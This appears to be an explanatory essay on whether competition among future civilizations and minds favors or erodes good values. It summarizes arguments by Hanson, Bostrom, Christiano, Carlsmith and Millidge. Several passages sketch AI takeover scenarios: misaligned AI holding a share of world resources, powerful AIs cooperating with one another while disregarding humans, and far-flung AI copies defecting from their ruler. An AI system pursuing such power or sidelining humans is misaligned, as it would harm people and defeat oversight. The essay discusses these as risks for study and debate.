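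Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fell behind would hurry after the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. He thought such a wave of settlers might have passed our solar system. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that less than 1 percent of each star's light was being intercepted, which would make sense if fast settlers had no use for resources that yield returns slowly. But his model also implies a visible wall of frontier activity at some distance, and astronomers haven't found one.

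Property rights could spare settlers the need to race, but Hanson argued in an email discussion in March 1998 that such rights would be hard to enforce. If the rights slowed most settlers down, some would slip ahead, like the "sooners" who entered Oklahoma before the land rush of 1889 began, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai suggested that regions would need to race only at their borders and could leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long.

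Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers take short steps, whereas seeds that crossed very long distances would need only a few steps, and so few generations. If a strategy leaves 1 percent more descendants per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs grow by about 2 percent in two generations and about 21,000-fold in a thousand. If long trips are practical, the first settlers' values might therefore survive the race largely intact.

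Hanson says other assumptions would also be reasonable, and he later emphasized his assumption about independent colonies. According to Hanson (2008), some of our descendants might enjoy plundering their surroundings, while others might want to disturb them as little as possible. Which kind prevails depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but there has been little coordination in nature on larger scales.

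### Minds that work without enjoying it

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could remove what we care about without anyone leaving Earth. He supposes that people can run minds on computers and copy them quickly, so that the most productive minds soon outnumber the rest.

In his first scenario, these minds buy specialized parts instead of doing everything themselves. One module plans, another calculates and a third negotiates, and a mind that remains a whole person costs more to run. If consciousness needs something like a whole person, it could disappear. The economy would continue to produce machines and discoveries more impressive than any we have, but nobody would be there to benefit from them.

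In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but stop doing anything for fun. Bostrom suggests that humor, dancing and art evolved partly because they were useful as displays, since it is hard for a sick or stupid person to be a brilliant dancer or a good comedian. An employer who could inspect a mind's abilities directly wouldn't need the display, and minds that skipped it would have more time for work.

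The record so far seems to support optimism, since evolution started with microbes and produced people who write music. Bostrom answers that only planets where evolution happened to produce thinking beings have anyone to study the record, so our planet's success would look the same to us whether such successes were common or extremely rare. This is similar to the hindsight problem.

Moral knowledge wouldn't prevent either outcome by itself. A mind might understand that it was giving up something precious and still do it to avoid going out of business. Bostrom therefore proposes changing which minds succeed. For example, a government could tax minds that only work and subsidize those that live well. But if one country did this alone, minds elsewhere would outcompete its citizens.

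So the policy has to cover everybody, and Bostrom thinks this may require a singleton, a single power at the highest level of decision-making. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI system or a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. It would need to exist before people with other plans spread too far to control.

A single power that rules the whole world, or "singleton", has no rivals to defeat it if it becomes cruel, and no neighbors whose success could show its subjects that they are badly governed. Bostrom acknowledged in a 2006 paper that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. The secret ballot and the end of the slave trade spread from country to country. A singleton could adopt such a reform everywhere at once, but it could also prevent anyone from trying it.

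### Self-interest, altruism and patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about what selection favors. In *Why might the future be good?*, he describes two reasons to expect a good future. One is that people will create a society that is good to live in by looking after their own interests and bargaining with one another. The other is that altruists will use their influence to make the future good.

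Someone who believes the first of these pictures should now try to improve governments and markets and help people find out what makes them happy, while someone who believes the second should try to spread altruism and help altruists gain influence.

Christiano thinks that in the long run selection favors patience, not selfishness, even though selfish people keep resources that altruists would give away. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reasons to survive, gather resources and defend herself now, whether she eventually wants to create happy strangers or copies of herself. If she gives everything away too early, she will have no say in what happens later.

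Suppose two investors each earn 5 percent a year. One spends 3 percent of her wealth each year and the other spends 1 percent, so their fortunes grow by 2 and 4 percent a year. If the patient investor starts with only 1 percent of their combined wealth, she will have about 7 percent after a hundred years and more than 99 percent after five hundred. Her share grows at the same rate whether she is saving for a hospital or a monument to herself.

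History hasn't looked like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals don't plan over centuries, so evolution couldn't rely on them to seek food and offspring as a means to some distant goal, and had to make them want these things directly. People also can't pass on their values reliably. A philanthropist's children may care about racehorses instead, and the staff of her foundation will slowly shift its aims back toward what most people in their field believe. If future minds can plan far ahead and choose their successors' values, both obstacles disappear.

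Under these conditions, the first picture becomes less likely. Most people's self-interest concerns the next few decades of their own lives, so it will have less and less influence compared with preferences about the distant future. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create more people than they want around them, or to make sure later generations can enjoy life. Unless productive beings also happen to be happy, the first picture could lead to Bostrom's joyless economy.

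Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 percent of resources. To do so, they would have to create more than 99 times as much value per unit of resources as everyone else. That is plausible if, as he assumes, a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, but much less plausible for someone who cares mainly about how well each person lives.

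Patient people are also not necessarily good. The Nazis, for example, spoke of a Reich that would last a thousand years. Christiano replies that people tend to state generous preferences when they think about the far future, and that their concern usually widens once they have met their basic needs. He guesses that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he bases this mostly on academics and intellectuals. It also matters who is patient, because the few people who care intensely about the year 3000 may differ from the many who express generous preferences about it when asked.

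One reader objected that minds with stable, far-sighted values might be less efficient than cruder ones and lose before their patience became an advantage. Christiano answered that a competitor that can't reason about the future should be weak in the long run unless it wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He put the chance that people would get through the transition to machine intelligence with their values intact at between 50 and 90 percent.

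### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's claim that very different goals call for the same early moves was later named "strategy-stealing", after an argument in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then steal that strategy. Both would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

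In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that AI with goals nobody intended controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that if humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then all 100 players are in the same position and each can expect 1 percent of the future, so humans can expect 99 percent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage.

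Taylor's argument depends on there being a fixed total to divide. If a player with 1 percent of resources can destroy everything, the others' 99 percent doesn't protect them. The argument also requires that people want things they can postpone. Someone who wants power later can cut down a rainforest and sell the wood, but someone who wants the rainforest can't copy her, because the money can't restore it. The assumption works best for people who care only about the final total amount of good, and less well for those who want to protect particular people and places along the way.

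In a space race, the assumption may be nearly true. A civilization that wanted to create happy lives could send its seeds at full speed and start creating those lives only when no unclaimed stars were left. The seeds would have to carry instructions for the final stage, but these would add very little to their load. If the instructions slowed the seeds by one part in a billion, the seeds would be ten light-years behind after traveling ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the lag would never grow large enough to matter.

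The last galaxies to be settled would also keep their resources. Settlers burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one sooner, so a civilization that cares about happy lives would have no reason to burn them once there were no more galaxies to reach. But it would have to keep caring about happy lives through millions or billions of years of racing, during which nothing would reward it for doing so.

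### What agreement can prevent

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in San Francisco called "Can goodness compete?", in which he separated several worries that people often treat as one. The simplest is about labor. He thinks that once technology is advanced enough, AI will do almost any job better and more cheaply than humans can. But human values could still matter. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love is the reason for it, and the children are what the parents value. If an AI system replaced the guard, the parents' love could still be the reason for the work.

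Another worry is that it might be harder to make AI pursue good goals than bad ones, perhaps because goodness is harder to measure than profits or clicks. Carlsmith sets this problem aside too, by supposing that everyone can get AI to do exactly what they want. He then asks whether some people would lose because of what they want.

He distinguishes such cases from losses that all parties would prefer to avoid. In an invented example, two civilizations compete for 100 galaxies. If neither burns resources for speed, each gets 50. If only one does, burning a quarter of what it gets, it wins 80.

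| Who burns resources | What A has left to use | What B has left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 60 | 20 |
| Both | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A and B are each better off burning, whatever the other does, so they end up with 37.5 each when they could have had 50. This would happen even if both had excellent values. But both want to avoid this outcome, so they would sign an enforceable agreement not to burn. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier, which moral trade also depends on.

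Now suppose B has what Carlsmith calls locust-like values. It wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it will burn a whole galaxy if that makes its next trip 1 percent faster. An agreement not to burn offers B nothing it wants. A can't shame B into holding back, and it can't copy B's strategy without giving up most of what it hoped to save.

Carlsmith regards locusts as the hardest case, but he lists other ways that good values could be a disadvantage:

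- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or kill.
- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents mind and their rivals don't.
- Good agents may have to protect fragile human bodies.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Agents who act without thinking may move faster, even if they would regret their actions on reflection.

The second item is relevant to the spread of liberal values. Liberal countries have done well over the last century or so, and people often conclude that freedom makes countries strong. Carlsmith thinks a century is too short to test all the ways people could organize a society.

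Carlsmith admits that he deliberately chose a difficult example. For any set of values, one can imagine a rival designed to beat it, but that doesn't mean the rival will ever exist. Nobody today wants only to consume galaxies. He answers that values may still move gradually in that direction. People often start by wanting money or power for some purpose and then come to want it for its own sake. If such people gain an advantage, selection will push values toward those of the locusts, even if no one sets out to create locusts.

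Good values can also have advantages that the list leaves out. Someone known to keep promises gets better deals than someone who breaks them whenever it is useful, and people may volunteer to defend a society they love. The British navy's campaign against slave traders shows that a country can spend heavily on a moral cause and remain a great power, though Britain could do this partly because it was already the strongest naval power.

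### Is defense easier than attack?

The damage locusts could do depends on whether they can take what others already hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defense would be easier than attack in space. If so, careful civilizations could keep their galaxies, and locusts could use up only their own. The commenter estimated that leaving locusts completely alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value.

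The expected loss of 20 percent is based on the assumption that locusts destroy everything if attack is easier and nothing if defense is easier. But even with perfect defenses, locusts would keep any unclaimed galaxies they reached first. If they took a tenth of all galaxies when defense is easier, the expected loss would rise to 28 percent. The expected loss would be lower if locusts didn't win everything even when attack is easier, or if they never existed.

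Carlsmith was struck by how often people tell him they are confident that defense will beat offense in wars between stars, given how little anyone knows about such wars. If they are wrong, civilizations will have to build huge arsenals to protect themselves. Two ordinary rivals could agree to disarm, but locusts would not agree because they would enjoy the arms race.

Other comments described dangers that good defenses wouldn't stop. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a change in the state of empty space spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. If someone with modest resources could trigger it, every settlement would need policing. Another is that the first probes might leave before cautious people had decided what to do. A civilization that wanted a thousand years to think could find that less thoughtful rivals had already taken the nearest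 galaxies and it was too late to set rules for them.

### The price of control

If good values have a real disadvantage, the usual remedy is to limit the competition. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating locust-like agents, and limits on settling space, population growth, new technology and weapons. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. A government that stops dangerous values from growing has to identify them while their holders are still weak, and perhaps before they have done any harm.

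A world government could easily make the wrong decision. In the eighteenth century, planters and merchants would have called abolition a threat to civilization, and a world government made up of such people could have prevented any country from trying it. Carlsmith warns that people who ask for more control usually picture the version they would like best, but they may get tyranny, incompetence or a world that never learns anything new. Guilds and monopolies, for instance, have often used their power to keep out newcomers with better methods.

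Unchecked competition might also be less bleak than people fear. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, so if any mind that can think about itself is conscious, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as a rainforest, since different strategies can win in different places, as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Carlsmith finds it harder to believe that such a world would contain much joy or kindness to the weak. He suggests that people might see it much as they see nature, which some admire and others find horrifying because of the suffering in it.

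Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like values, despite the dangers. When a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that his answer, the right mix of freedom and control, was not very exciting.

A democracy can ban slavery and violent takeovers without deciding how everyone should live, and its courts and elections can limit those who enforce the bans. But democracies have had rivals and neighbors to learn from, and their officials have depended on millions of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate. A world government with an AI workforce would have neither check unless people deliberately built replacements.

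Another questioner asked what would happen if a peaceful, restrained civilization met aliens who had never stopped competing. Carlsmith thought the peaceful civilization would lose or get caught up in wasteful conflict. He guessed that life is so rare that we will probably never meet aliens.

### Did competition make people kind?

Carlsmith and Bostrom treat competition mainly as a threat to good values. In a December 2025 talk in San Diego, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition created those values. Humans evolved under harsh competition, which led them to love their friends, enjoy play and get angry at cheats.

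Millidge first disputes the idea that competition leads to a single ruthless winner. Plankton have competed for sunlight in much the same water for billions of years, yet there are still a vast number of plankton species. An organism can't use the same energy for both armor and speed, so species specialize in different things. A very successful species also becomes the most rewarding target for predators and parasites, which reduces its advantage. Similarly, when one country becomes too powerful, others often form an alliance against it.

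Millidge thinks cooperation is one of the strongest competitive strategies, because a group that works together can beat people who fight alone. Affection and loyalty hold such groups together, and anger and even envy help motivate members to punish those who take more than their share. Later generations turned these feelings into ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism. Darwin made a similar argument about loyal tribes, but Millidge expects the argument to apply to AI systems as well. Many competing AIs might also need something like trust and fairness.

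Cooperation evolves only in some circumstances, however, and Millidge names six conditions.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The weak can join forces against a bully | One system could outgrow every coalition |
| Gains from working together | Otherwise one side's gain is the other's loss | Systems with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
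| A need to stop cheating | Many human values exist to deter cheats | AIs that can read one another's minds might not need such values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs could remember everyone's conduct indefinitely |
| Good communication | Parties can make plans and settle disputes | AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited ability to calculate | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | AIs might work out exactly when stealing pays |

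The fourth condition comes from a standard result about repeated games. Suppose two parties get 3 points each when they both cooperate and 1 each when they both cheat, and a party that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. After someone cheats, the partner never cooperates with them again. If *w* is the chance of another round each time, a party that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points, and one that cheats at once can expect 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

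$$w \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So selfish parties will cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. But suppose one party is so strong that it gets 4 points a round even when the other resists. It has no reason to settle for the 3 points it would get by cooperating, however often they meet. Memory and communication can't help the weaker party unless it finds allies.

A reader of Millidge's talk objected that humans learned to be good to other humans of similar power, but that what we have done to other species is not encouraging. Chickens have lived alongside people for thousands of years without becoming our partners. If AI systems become much stronger than we are, they might treat one another fairly and still treat us as we treat chickens. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs doesn't have to include humans. He hopes that if most AIs have roughly decent goals, they will band together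 against any that don't, and he suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part.

Millidge also notes that a system can be stronger than each of its rivals without being stronger than all of them together, so a coalition could still threaten it. This gives AIs a good reason to ally with each other, but they have reason to include humans only if humans have something to contribute.

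Another reader questioned whether cooperation of this kind is worth wanting. Some people care about their friends for their own sake, and others cooperate only while it benefits them. Both may behave identically for years, but those who cooperate for the benefits will betray an ally as soon as they can gain by it. Evolution gave humans real affection, perhaps because our ancestors couldn't calculate every advantage in advance, and a mind that can calculate them doesn't need affection. Millidge makes the same point in his sixth condition. He says that AIs that could always work out the best time to cheat might still build a civilization, but not one with values as moral philosophers understand them.

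A third reader compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep contracts. We are glad they do, but a world of corporations with no people in it would contain nobody to care about. This is close to Bostrom's first scenario: competition could preserve honesty and fair dealing while eliminating everyone who benefits from them.

In reply to such comments, Millidge says that competition can produce goodness, not that it always does. That weaker claim fits the history of slavery. Competition between states sometimes helped slaves, as when armies recruited them in exchange for their freedom, but at other times it rewarded the states with the most profitable plantations.

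### Whether values and competition can ever separate

Christiano hopes that competition will eventually stop changing what people want. Once minds can plan far ahead and choose successors who share their values, each group can compete as hard as any other and still keep its original values. One reason to doubt this will happen is that some values take fewer resources to preserve than others.

Suppose two AI civilizations each double their abilities with each new generation of minds they design. The careless one takes ten months per generation, while the careful one takes eleven because it spends a month checking that the new minds share its values. After about nine years the careless civilization is twice as powerful as the other, and after about 92 years it is more than a thousand times as powerful. The careful civilization can't skip the checks to keep up, because doing so would risk the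 values it is competing to preserve.

Human societies face similar choices. A government that worries about losing its people's loyalty may censor books, forbid travel and control its colonies tightly. A less controlling country will lose colonies and its young people will change their minds, but its language and customs may spread much farther. The countries that tried hardest to stay the same are generally not the most powerful ones today.

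Selection doesn't favor complete indifference either. A civilization whose successors share nothing with it has in effect left no descendants, so its indifference can't spread. Computers can also copy information almost perfectly by comparing several copies and correcting the errors, which animals can't do with their values. This makes it easy to preserve a mind unchanged. It helps less when a civilization has to invent better minds, because comparing copies of an old mind can't establish whether a new kind of mind has understood the old values correctly.

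If competition keeps changing values, today's values, good or bad, will probably not last unaltered. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to preserve that goal through thousands of redesigns while more flexible rivals gained on it. Past choices could still matter a great deal, much as body plans that evolved more than 500 million years ago persist in animals today despite constant competition. People who wanted to influence such a future couldn't expect to settle the details, so they would try to create successors that could grow in many directions and still be worth caring about.

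Even a single world power might not end competition, because its own parts could compete with each other. Millidge observes that a pharaoh couldn't conquer the world partly because he had to send generals, who might decide to become pharaoh themselves. On Earth, an AI ruler could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. But a message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and one to a distant galaxy may take billions. Copies that far away would have to make their own decisions, and some might begin to reproduce for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer. He thinks a ruler who expected its settlers' values to change would see no point in sending them. A rival that didn't care about this change would send settlers anyway.
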